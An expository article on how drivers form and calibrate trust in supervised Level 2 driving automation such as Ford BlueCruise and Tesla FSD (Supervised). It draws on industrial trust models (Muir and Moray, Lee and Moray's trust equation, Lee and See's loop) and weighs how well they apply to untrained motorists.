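# How Ordinary Drivers Calibrate Their Trust in Driving Automation They Must Supervise

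## What a supervising driver must do and what calibrated trust means

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver keeps watching the road. Several carmakers sell it, and anyone with a driving licence may use it. Researchers study how much drivers trust the automation, whether that trust matches what it can do, and which features of the car improve the match.

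A driver sets out on an ordinary motorway trip in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. After joining the motorway, the driver centres the car in a lane with visible markings on both sides, looks ahead, holds the wheel and switches BlueCruise on. A symbol on the instrument panel shows that hands-free mode is active, and the driver lets go of the wheel. The technical details in this example come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced two fatal crashes partly to drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise.

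From then on the car stays centred in its lane, holds the speed the driver has set, slows behind slower traffic and speeds up again when the way is clear. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze and head position, and the system alerts the driver if they look away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. The driver is still responsible for the rest of the driving, including spotting hazards and noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

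Now the van in front swerves into the next lane and reveals a stopped car. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for stationary vehicles (those the sensors have never registered as moving), even when the sensors have detected them. Ford's reason is that at long range the sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still act, but only if radar and camera together give it high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at high speed and at night. The Mach-E may therefore neither brake nor warn the driver, who has to see the stopped car and brake or steer. The first alert comes after the driver has looked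 away for five seconds, and at 70 mph the Mach-E travels about 156 metres in that time.

Ford does not mention the 65 mph rule in the owner's manual. It tells drivers that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system and that they must keep their eyes on the road, which is true but much less useful. Tesla is more forthcoming about a similar weakness. It warns in the *Limitations and Warnings* chapter of its manual that above 80 km/h its cruise control may not brake when the vehicle ahead moves aside and leaves a stationary one in the path.

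### Why the duty differs between Level 2 and Level 3

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system on the six-level scale, from 0 to 5, that the engineering body SAE International uses to classify driving automation. Its chart for the general public (SAE International, 2022) puts warnings and momentary assistance at Level 0, help with either steering or speed at Level 1, and help with both at Level 2. At all three levels, the driver must supervise constantly. A Level 3 feature drives the car under limited conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A Level 4 feature never requires a takeover but still works only under limited conditions, and a Level 5 feature would work under all conditions.

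Responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the system between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the underlying standard, says that features from Level 3 upwards perform the complete driving task, including avoiding crashes. Had the Mach-E been a Level 3 car operating within its limits, the system would have had to deal with the stopped vehicle or ask the driver to take over in time, and a driver reading a book would have done nothing wrong. A Level 2 system is not guaranteed to make such a request. It may not detect a problem, so the absence of a warning is no evidence that the road ahead is clear.

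The difference also limits how far findings about one level apply to the other. An experiment that times how quickly people take the wheel after a Level 3 request doesn't test whether they would notice trouble unprompted, as a Level 2 driver must.

Drivers cannot be expected to know any of this from the level numbers. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the speaker calls the standard an engineering document that is "not really aimed at the general public". Carmakers have also added their own grades. Mercedes-Benz describes its newest supervised system as "Level 2++", which is not on SAE's scale.

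Level 3 systems are almost unavailable to car buyers for now. Mercedes had the only one certified for American drivers, and it worked on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that the company has paused it. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW has left its system off the revised 7 Series for lack of demand, although development continues. In October 2026, the Associated Press' *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026) found no passenger car in production that let the driver look away. General Motors is aiming for 2028. Until then, a private motorist who uses automated steering almost certainly has to supervise it.

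### The systems on sale in late 2026

**Ford BlueCruise** has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph on limited-access highways that meet Ford's mapping and lane-width criteria. The Associated Press puts these at more than 130,000 miles in North America. In the hands-required mode, the driver must keep some force on the steering wheel, and a visual warning appears after 15 seconds without it. The Mach-E in the example ran version 1.0. New Fords have version 1.4, and Ford's customers have covered a billion hands-free miles (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). A second generation will arrive in 2027 on a new electric pickup. It should handle merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp, with the driver still watching (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*).

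General Motors has sold **Super Cruise** since 2017 and now offers it on more than 20 models. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road. Levin notes that Super Cruise, like today's BlueCruise, can follow a lane and overtake slower cars but cannot manage a motorway interchange.

**Tesla Autopilot** combined cruise control with a lane-centering function called Autosteer, and drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, as Jacobs explains in *Tesla is making drivers pay monthly for features the car already has*. Tesla withdrew Autopilot from new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, and new cars there come with cruise control only, according to Reuters' *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving in US, Canada* (2026). That is Level 1 under SAE's definitions. Tesla's manuals still give instructions for cars that have Autosteer, so the system examined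 in older studies of Autopilot drivers is still in use.

**Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised)** is the subscription that now provides automated steering. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, but it works on city streets as well as motorways. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

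Whether a Tesla driver may let go of the wheel depends on the car. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model 3 manual does not require drivers to hold it constantly. A cabin camera monitors attention, and if it cannot clearly see the driver's hands and arms, a message asks the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. The chapter of the same name for older Model S cars requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The legal position is the same in both, and Tesla tells Model 3 owners, "You are driving Model 3 at all times."

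### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on automation in aircraft, ships, factories and vehicles. It defines **trust** as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A driver who lets BlueCruise take a long bend at 70 mph is uncertain because the software is hidden, and vulnerable because an error could cause a crash. **Reliance** is the observable behaviour of leaving a task to the system. A driver with their hands in their lap is relying on the system to steer, and a driver looking at a phone is relying on it to watch the road.

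**Calibration** is the match between a driver's trust and what the system can do. **Over-trust** is trust that exceeds the system's capability, as when the Mach-E's driver assumes the car will brake for anything solid. Lee and See call trust that falls short of the system's capability **distrust**.

**Resolution** is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. As an invented example, suppose both could be scored from 0 to 100. A system's capability is 20 on a wet road with worn markings and 90 on a dry, freshly painted one, but its driver's trust rises only from 60 to 70. Resolution is poor because trust changes by just 10 points while capability changes by 70. The driver over-trusts the system by 40 points in the wet and under-trusts it by 20 in the dry. On some road between these extremes, trust would match capability, so it would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who measured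 it only there. In practice, researchers judge calibration more often than they compute it, according to *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a paper on how drivers' trust forms and how to assess it.

**Specificity** is how finely trust distinguishes between parts of the system and between moments, which Lee and See call functional and temporal specificity. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the lane centering but doubts the cruise control's response to stopped cars. With high temporal specificity, the same driver's trust drops when the van ahead starts to swerve and recovers once the lane is clear. The stopped-car case calls for both. A driver with a single overall opinion of BlueCruise could be right about it on average over thousands of miles and still be wrong when a stopped car appears ahead.

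Lee and See take their next two terms from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. **Misuse** is relying on automation where one should not, such as answering messages while BlueCruise steers. **Disuse** is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when a driver never switches lane centering on again after one clumsy correction in roadworks, even on a long, empty, well-marked motorway. Trained people do both. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

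**Complacency** means checking automation less often than its failures warrant. A commuter is complacent if, after a month without incident, they look up only every few seconds on a route with frequent lane closures. Some researchers use the word as a synonym for over-trust, as *Trust in automated vehicles* notes. Separating complacency, a habit of checking too little, from over-trust, an attitude, is more useful because a bored driver can stop checking without trusting the car more.

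### When trust and reliance come apart

Trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, as Lee and See put it. People tend to use what they trust, so their behaviour often indicates their trust, but reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. Someone three hours into a drive may distrust the lane centering, having felt it wander, and use it anyway because their shoulders ache. Another driver may trust it completely and still watch the road constantly, out of habit or because the camera will otherwise set off an alert. A third may trust it but leave it off because the exit is a mile away.

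A driver who watches the road may have well-calibrated trust or may only be avoiding the attention alert, and gaze-camera data can't distinguish the two. A design change that makes drivers look up more has changed their reliance on the automation, but we need separate evidence to know whether it has changed their trust.

At Level 2, the driver may leave the steering to the system but must always watch the road, however rarely the system fails. Taken literally, this means the right amount of reliance for watching is zero at every level of capability. Calibrating trust still matters because drivers' expectations affect how closely they watch. A driver who expects the system to have trouble with stationary cars has a foot near the brake when the van pulls out, while one who expects no trouble has less reason to be looking, whatever the manual requires. More trust is therefore not automatically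 better. *Trust in automated vehicles* criticises researchers who still aim for maximum trust, and argues that trust should follow the system's reliability in the situation at hand.

### Who the supervisor is

Researchers would call the person who has to manage all this a non-expert supervisor, meaning someone with an ordinary driving licence and no required training on the system. They may have borrowed the car that morning. They may also have driven for thirty years, but overseeing a machine that drives is a different skill from driving.

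The formal preparation can be very short. To enable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla owner parks the car, reads a pop-up window and touches "Yes". The company recommends, but does not require, practising how to disengage the system somewhere without other road users.

Nobody oversees this driver from the next seat or a control room, and the nearest substitute is the monitoring camera. There are also no shift limits, so a private motorist can supervise a car for ten hours, at night, after a full day's work. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the camera in the 2022 Mach-E to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

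That leaves the driver to work out where the system fails. Tesla states that learning the limitations is the owner's responsibility. In the same chapter, it warns drivers never to predict when the car will stop at an intersection or continue through it, because its behaviour "may appear inconsistent". The warning is sensible, but it also means that the driver's **mental model**, the working understanding of what the system does and where it fails, will have gaps that careful reading cannot fill.

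## Trust models built on industrial operators

A driver who cannot learn from the manual exactly where the system fails must still decide how closely to watch it. In Lee and See's account, trust guides how much people rely on a machine that is too complex for them to understand fully. Much of the theory of how such trust forms comes from experiments, beginning in the late 1980s, in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Its automatic controllers sometimes failed, and researchers recorded what participants trusted and what they chose to operate by hand.

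It made sense for trust models to start with industrial operators. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) point out that the users of automation were historically highly trained people in fields such as aviation and process control. These operators start, monitor and adjust a process that otherwise runs itself, which engineers call supervisory control, and a driver using BlueCruise has much the same job.

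### From trusting people to trusting machines

Muir, who began publishing a theory of trust in machines in 1987, based it on two accounts of trust between people, as Jieun Lee describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Muir took from Barber the idea that trust means expecting that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will do their jobs competently, and that they will put the interests of those who depend on them before their own. Muir took from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna the idea that trust in close relationships develops in stages. People first find a partner's behaviour predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith that the partner will behave well in situations the couple have never faced.

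These ideas apply fairly easily to an automatic pump. The pump is predictable if it has behaved consistently so far. An operator who considers it dependable judges the pump as a whole to be sound. An operator with faith in the pump expects it to cope with conditions in which it has not yet run. Muir expected trust in a machine to develop in the same order as trust in a person.

Muir and Moray (1996) tested this in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation Part II*. In Jieun Lee's rebuilt version of the plant, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump and a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk because it has burnt, and returns cooler milk to the start. The participant tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible and can run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and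 Moray varied the quality of the pump's control and of its display, and asked participants about their trust after each session.

Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. The predictability of a fault mattered as much as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. That makes sense if the operator can compensate for a constant error, for example by setting the pump higher when it always delivers a fifth too little. The operator can't do this when the error keeps changing.

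Trust developed in the reverse of the expected order. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the participants having read what the automation was for before they had seen much of what it did, so they could have faith in its purpose but could not yet judge its behaviour. On this view, the basis of trust depends on the information available at the time, so trust has no fixed stages.

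Later attempts to repeat the result support that caution. Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba, a larger group than the original, and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. In a further group of engineering students, it was the main predictor at most points in the experiment. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) also report a failure to replicate the original sequence. In Jieun Lee's work, the occurrence and type of failures had relatively small effects on trust in the plant, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any sign of incompetence matters. The Japanese students used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants had, which Jieun Lee attributes to three decades of growing familiarity with automation. If that is right, findings about trust may become outdated as automation changes.

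Muir's comparison between people and machines has held up better than the stages. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), participants delegated control of a pump either to automation or to what they believed was another person, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust correlated with delegation for both kinds of partner, but more weakly when participants thought the partner was human. One possible reason is that operators feel they share responsibility with a person but bear it alone with a machine.

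### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray wanted to predict how much trust would change and how fast. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes their 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that a pump failed during one trial on one day and during every trial on another. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale.

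They were "operators" only in the sense that they operated the simulation. Raeth and Reising (1998) call them inexperienced in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray both reviewed. It gives the fitted equation as:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

The symbols have these meanings:

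- T is trust, from 1 to 10.
- P is performance, the output of operator and automation together as a percentage of the best possible.
- F is the size of the fault, meaning how far the pump departs on average from what the operator asked for. Lee and Moray coded departures of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent as 1, 2, 3 and 4. With no fault, F is 0.
- t is the current interval of six minutes, and t−1 is the interval before it.

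The following example leaves out the full model's random error term. Suppose the plant runs at a steady 80 percent with no faults. The two performance terms then contribute 0.062 × 80 − 0.062 × 0.210 × 80 = 3.918 in every interval. Trust stops changing when 0.570 T + 3.918 equals T, which happens at T = 9.11.

If a pump then develops the largest fault, coded 4, for one interval while the operator holds output at 80 percent, trust falls to 0.570 × 9.11 + 3.918 − 0.740 × 4 = 6.15. In the next interval the pump works again, and trust rises to 0.570 × 6.15 + 3.918 + 0.296 × 4 = 8.61. The last term speeds up the recovery. Without it, trust would have reached only about 7.4. After that, the gap between trust and its original level of 9.11 shrinks by 43 percent in each interval.

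| Six-minute interval | Trust if the fault lasts one interval | Trust if the fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

If the fault had also cut output to 60 percent in the first interval, trust would have dropped to 4.91. Faults therefore reduce trust both directly and through lost production. When a fault persists, the equation gives a slow decline in trust towards 5.0 while output stays the same. Lee and See report that real operators' trust recovers once they understand a lasting fault and learn to work around it. In the equation, that recovery can only come through P, with every ten points of regained output eventually adding about 1.1 points of trust.

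The most useful idea in the equation is inertia. More than half of current trust carries over from the previous interval, so one good or bad episode never determines current trust by itself. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier intervals did not improve the fit, but older events still affect current trust through T(t−1).

The equation has limits as a general law of trust, though. With perfect output and no faults, it predicts that trust will settle at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) attributes such overshoots to the linear rule. In its comparison, a Bayesian model, in which trust stabilises with repeated use, predicted people's ratings better. All the models in that comparison used only the robot's performance history, so it did not test Lee and Moray's separate term for faults.

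Under a linear rule, equal gains and losses in performance also change trust by equal amounts, but *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several studies in which failures moved trust much more than successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. There may also be thresholds, since Lee and See cite estimates that trust drops sharply once reliability falls below 90, 70 or 60 percent, depending on the system.

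Lee and Moray told participants that they would be assessing the plant's performance by rating its predictability and dependability, and their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged people to rate trust in line with output, which may account for part of the equation's good fit.

### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 study turned from what people feel about a controller to whether they use it, and found that trust alone is a poor guide. Operators also weigh how well they could do the job themselves. They tend towards automatic control when their trust in the controller exceeds their confidence in their own manual skill, and towards manual control when the difference goes the other way. In slightly simplified notation, the equation that Raeth and Reising reproduce is:

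A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a [T(t) − S(t)] + b B + e(t)

A is the percentage of the work the operator leaves to automation, T is trust and S is self-confidence. B is the operator's general bias for or against automation, and e is random variation. The weights φ, a and b determine how much A depends on past use, the gap between trust and self-confidence, and bias, respectively.

Two operators might both rate their trust in the pump at 6. One rates their own skill at 8 and leans towards manual control, while the other rates it at 3 and leaves the pump on automatic. If a fault cuts both trust ratings to 4, the second operator still has a reason to use the automation, though a weaker one, because 4 is still above 3. The A(t−1) term also adds inertia, since people tend to stay with whatever they were doing.

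The underlying experiments appear in John Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Trust, self-confidence and individual bias together explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults produced the same result, and the biases estimated with the model matched people's stated attitudes to automation. This is strong evidence for a laboratory study of behaviour, although a model that includes past use will always fit the data well when people rarely change their minds.

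Self-confidence helps explain why experts and novices differ. Lee and See describe a comparison by Riley in which students had more confidence in themselves than pilots, who were used to working with automation. The students also distrusted the automation more and gave it fewer tasks. Lee and See also cite a study of a car navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and reliance more in a city the driver knew well than in an unfamiliar one. The aid was equally inaccurate in both cities, but drivers could use their own knowledge in the familiar one.

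### Complacency and the ironies of automation

An operator who chooses automatic control still has to monitor it. In the last of John Lee's experiments, participants checked automation more often when they did not trust it. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh examined the same relationship by asking when people stop checking.

Participants in the experiment used a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Sometimes the automation missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice and step in. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with constant automation caught about a third of its failures, compared with roughly four in five for those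 whose automation kept changing. When reliability was constant, even if it was mediocre, people seem to have concluded that they could stop checking the gauges.

The effect depended on participants having other work to do. Lee and See note in their review that people detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task. They also report that the researchers got the same findings with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which answers the objections that the participants were novices and that the automation failed unrealistically often. Training in the surrounding job evidently does not solve the problem. In a later experiment, however, participants who took back the monitoring task for ten minutes detected failures much better afterwards.

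A trusting personality does not explain complacency either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave participants a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. Under constant reliability, people who scored high detected 53.4 percent of failures and people who scored low detected 18.7 percent, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

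Moray raised a more basic objection to the word "complacency". Looking at a gauge takes time that an operator could spend on something else, so even an operator using the best possible monitoring strategy will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the operator checked too little. To show that, a researcher has to compare how often the operator looked with how often the risk of failure justified looking.

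In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge explained why the supervisor's job is hard. Designers automate the parts of a task they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and operators who seldom control the process by hand gradually lose the skill of doing so. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

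Improving the automation can therefore make the human's task harder. As failures become rarer, operators get less practice, have less reason to pay attention, and face stranger problems when a failure does occur. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

### The loop that connects trust and reliance

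By 2004 researchers had much evidence about faults, confidence and monitoring, but no single account of how these were related. Lee and See provided a closed-loop model that connected them.

In Lee and See's model, an operator learns about a pump from its display, from watching it and from colleagues. The operator then forms beliefs, for instance that the pump runs slow after a restart, and trust is the attitude that grows from these beliefs. People sometimes arrive at trust by reasoning and sometimes by relying on a category ("this manufacturer makes good pumps"), but Lee and See hold that trust is fundamentally a feeling, and that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

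Trust then combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on to form an intention to rely on it. The operator acts on that intention unless something prevents it, such as a lack of time or a mistake in setting up the controller. Once the pump is running automatically, its behaviour gives the operator new information, and the process repeats.

Operators' trust in automation affects whether they use it, and using it affects their trust, so small differences can grow. Suppose two operators start with almost the same level of trust, but only one switches the automation on. That operator sees it work and trusts it more, while the other has no reason to change their mind. This feedback can also inflate trust, since people who trust a machine watch it less and may miss its occasional faults.

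Gao and Lee (2006) modelled this part of the loop mathematically in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. In their model, the operator's belief about the automation's capability moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the truth at each step while information is available, and drifts back towards its starting point when it isn't. Trust follows this belief with a delay.

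In an invented example, a controller has a true capability of 80 out of 100, an operator initially believes it is 40, and belief moves half of the remaining distance at each step. While the controller runs, belief rises toward 80, reaching 60, 70 and then 75. If the operator switches to manual, belief falls back toward 40, to 57.5 and then 48.75, although the controller's capability has not changed. Gao and Lee distinguish such machines, whose quality shows only in use, from machines such as an air traffic radar, which an air traffic controller can judge even while ignoring its advice. Lee and See think the difficulty of observing idle automation may be one reason why trust in the 1992 experiment did not recover fully after faults.

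The loop describes how information changes trust. Lee and See also sort that information into three kinds, following a distinction that Lee and Moray had drawn in 1992:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including its reliability so far.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended.

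A driver whose cruise control has slowed for traffic hundreds of times has excellent evidence about its performance, and might expect the Mach-E to brake for the stopped car. Knowing the cruise control's process (Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles) or its purpose (Ford did not design it to avoid crashes) would lead the driver to a different expectation. Lee and See argue that trust with only one of these bases tends to be fragile, and that designers should give people all three kinds of information in a form they can absorb.

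Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013, organised much of the same material by the source of trust. Jieun Lee's thesis describes their three layers. **Dispositional trust** is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. **Situational trust** depends on external circumstances, such as workload and risk, and internal ones, such as mood and self-confidence. **Learned trust** comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it forms before first use, from a brand's reputation or experience with similar products, and the rest changes during use as the person sees how the system performs.

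The layers in Hoff and Bashir's model help separate causes that a single trust rating combines. Two people may both rate their trust in a new system 7 out of 10, one because they like technology in general and the other because a friend praised that system. If the system fails, the second person has a reason to doubt the friend's advice, while the first person's general attitude may not change. But the model has no equation for predicting how far either rating would fall. Some of the influences it describes also overlap. Jieun Lee points out that dispositional factors also affect how dependable a system seems once people are using it.

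### Assumptions the models share

These models differ in form, but their evidence comes largely from settings with four features in common.

Operators received frequent feedback. Lee and Moray's equation requires a new performance figure every six minutes, and in Gao and Lee's model, beliefs improve only while information keeps arriving. A machine that works perfectly for months and then fails once provides very little of the information either model needs to match trust to capability.

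The models also treat every fault as if the operator had noticed it. F in the 1992 equation is the actual size of a fault, so in the worked example trust would fall from 9.11 to 6.15 even if nobody had seen the pump fail. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that their version treats pilots as perfect detectors of faults. That assumption is unsafe, because participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study missed most failures of constant-reliability automation.

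Participants also had a clear goal and could learn which temperatures were acceptable and what each controller was supposed to do. Professional operators must complete extensive training. Pak and colleagues warn that findings from these professional fields may not transfer to consumer technology, whose users choose their own purposes and often receive no training.

Finally, operators had time to decide. In Gao and Lee's model, a preference for automatic or manual control builds gradually until it crosses a threshold. That is plausible in a dairy, where a person can watch the pump for several minutes before taking over. Riley told Raeth and Reising that the process-control simulation ran much more slowly than military flying, where decisions come second by second. Raeth and Reising still ran the equation in 12-second steps, though they conceded that six-minute steps would have been more accurate.

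## Whether operator models fit ordinary drivers

Lee and Moray's equation updates an operator's trust every six minutes, in which time a car at 70 mph covers seven miles. A driver using BlueCruise may pass through roadworks, a rain shower and a busy junction in that time, and could crash in under four seconds. Unlike the operator of a simulated dairy, the driver also has no required training on the system, no supervisor and a phone within reach. Even so, the operator models are accurate about drivers in some respects.

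### Links that also hold on the road

Lee and See's review drew on studies of drivers, including the one on navigation aids in familiar and unfamiliar cities, so their loop was based on more than factory work. Later driving research has found some of the same links. In 2016, Hergeth and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in driving automation and recorded how often they checked on it. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a strong relationship between the two, in which higher trust was associated with less checking. Muir and Moray had found the same in the simulated plant. Hergeth's study used highly automated driving, closer to Level 3 than to Level 2, so the relationship may be weaker or stronger among drivers who must watch constantly.

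Failures lower drivers' trust too. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, put volunteers in a simulated Level 3 car that followed another vehicle at a safe distance. At a random moment in each drive, the automation began to tailgate. In half of the drives, a message then told the participant to brake. After four drives of about five minutes each, the 50 participants with valid data trusted automated driving less than before, particularly its reliability and its handling of complex situations. Whether the message appeared affected their trust after each drive more than the amount of traffic did.

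A Level 2 driver may get no warning, so the drives without warnings better indicate what happens when BlueCruise fails to slow for a stopped car. Drivers could also learn from mistakes more safely in the simulator, where a collision only ended the run.

These studies support the direction of the effects in the operator models, but they do not show that the estimated sizes apply to ordinary drivers. Lee and Moray estimated that each step in fault size lowered trust in a pump by 0.740 points, and there is no reason to expect the same figure when a car drifts towards a lane line.

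### Seconds instead of minutes

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarises an article of the same name that he wrote with Steve Casner and Edwin Hutchins. The article compares drivers with airline pilots. Pilots train extensively but can still take minutes to work out what has gone wrong. They usually have that long because a cruising airliner is five or six miles up. Drivers have far less training and may have only a fraction of a second. Norman says a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly, and a car doing 60 mph travels about 900 feet in ten seconds. Schwarz cites longer times for drivers returning from a high level of automation: around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

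Such figures are too pessimistic for a Level 2 driver who is supervising properly. Suppose the van ahead of the Mach-E pulls aside and reveals the stopped car 100 metres away. At 70 mph, hard braking takes about 55 metres, which leaves the driver 45 metres, or just under a second and a half, to react. A driver who is already looking ahead with a foot near the brake might react in time, but one who first has to look up from a phone almost certainly will not.

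The time a driver needs therefore depends heavily on what the driver was doing beforehand. A pump operator who looks up late still has time to think, but a driver's decision about how closely to watch often determines the outcome before the fault occurs. Gao and Lee's model, in which a preference builds gradually, could plausibly describe a driver deciding on a motorway slip road whether to switch on BlueCruise, but it does not describe the same driver braking for a stopped car.

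According to Pak and Rovira, Inagaki argued in 2006 that each mode of transport needs its own research on automation, because drivers have less training than pilots and face greater time pressure.

### Faults that leave no trace

Drivers do get frequent feedback about some faults. They can feel the car wander in its lane and adjust their trust in the steering within a few miles. But they get no feedback about the cruise control's weakness with stationary cars unless they come up behind one.

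The worst outcomes are also too rare for anyone to learn from directly. Norman gives the American death rate in 2014 as roughly one per 100 million vehicle miles. At 12,000 miles a year, a driver would take more than 8,000 years to cover that distance. The rate is for road travel in general, not travel with automation, but it shows why one person's clean record is weak evidence about rare, fatal errors.

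Professionals can make up for missing experience through instruction. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) contrasts pilots and industrial operators, who are trained on their systems' limits, with members of the public, who often do not know those limits. Reading about the limits may not help for long. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 system, read the relevant part of the manual before driving. Limits they never encountered on the road disappeared from their mental models. Private motorists have no equivalent of the simulators in which pilots rehearse rare failures.

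Phones can also distract drivers. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, people missed failures when they had other work, but the researchers had set that work as part of the job. A driver chooses the competing activity, which is often more interesting than the road. The driver may then miss hazards as well as evidence about the automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* suggests that activities unrelated to driving hinder calibration because they stop drivers from observing how the system behaves. Someone who answers messages through a near miss learns nothing from it, and may count the trip as one that went well.

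### Different users, different trust

The people in trust experiments may also not represent ordinary drivers. Pak and Rovira surveyed 146 people in three groups: cadets at the US Military Academy, civilian students of about the same age, and older adults, who were 70 on average. Each read 16 short stories about somebody using automation in consumer electronics, banking, transport or health. The technology worked well in half the stories and badly in the rest. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the character should trust the technology.

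| Group | Mean trust, reliable technology | Mean trust, unreliable technology | Mean trust, transport stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

Only the students behaved as the operator models predict, trusting reliable technology much more than unreliable technology. Reliability made no significant difference to the trust of cadets and older adults, so their trust had very poor resolution. Cadets did trust automation that gives information (5.8) much more than automation that acts on its own (3.5), a distinction students did not make.

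The older adults rated transport 6.3 even though half of those stories described a blind-spot alert or an automatic braking system that worked badly. Pak and Rovira suggest that older people welcome anything that helps them keep driving, though they did not measure this.

All four domains in the survey were consumer ones, so it does not show that people trust consumer products differently from professional equipment. Each combination of domain, reliability and type of automation was also represented by only one story, so an apparent difference between banking and transport may come from the particular devices. Participants judged what a fictional character should do and did not use any automation themselves. The results do justify caution about student samples, because a coefficient estimated from 20-year-olds could be badly wrong for a retired driver with a new car.

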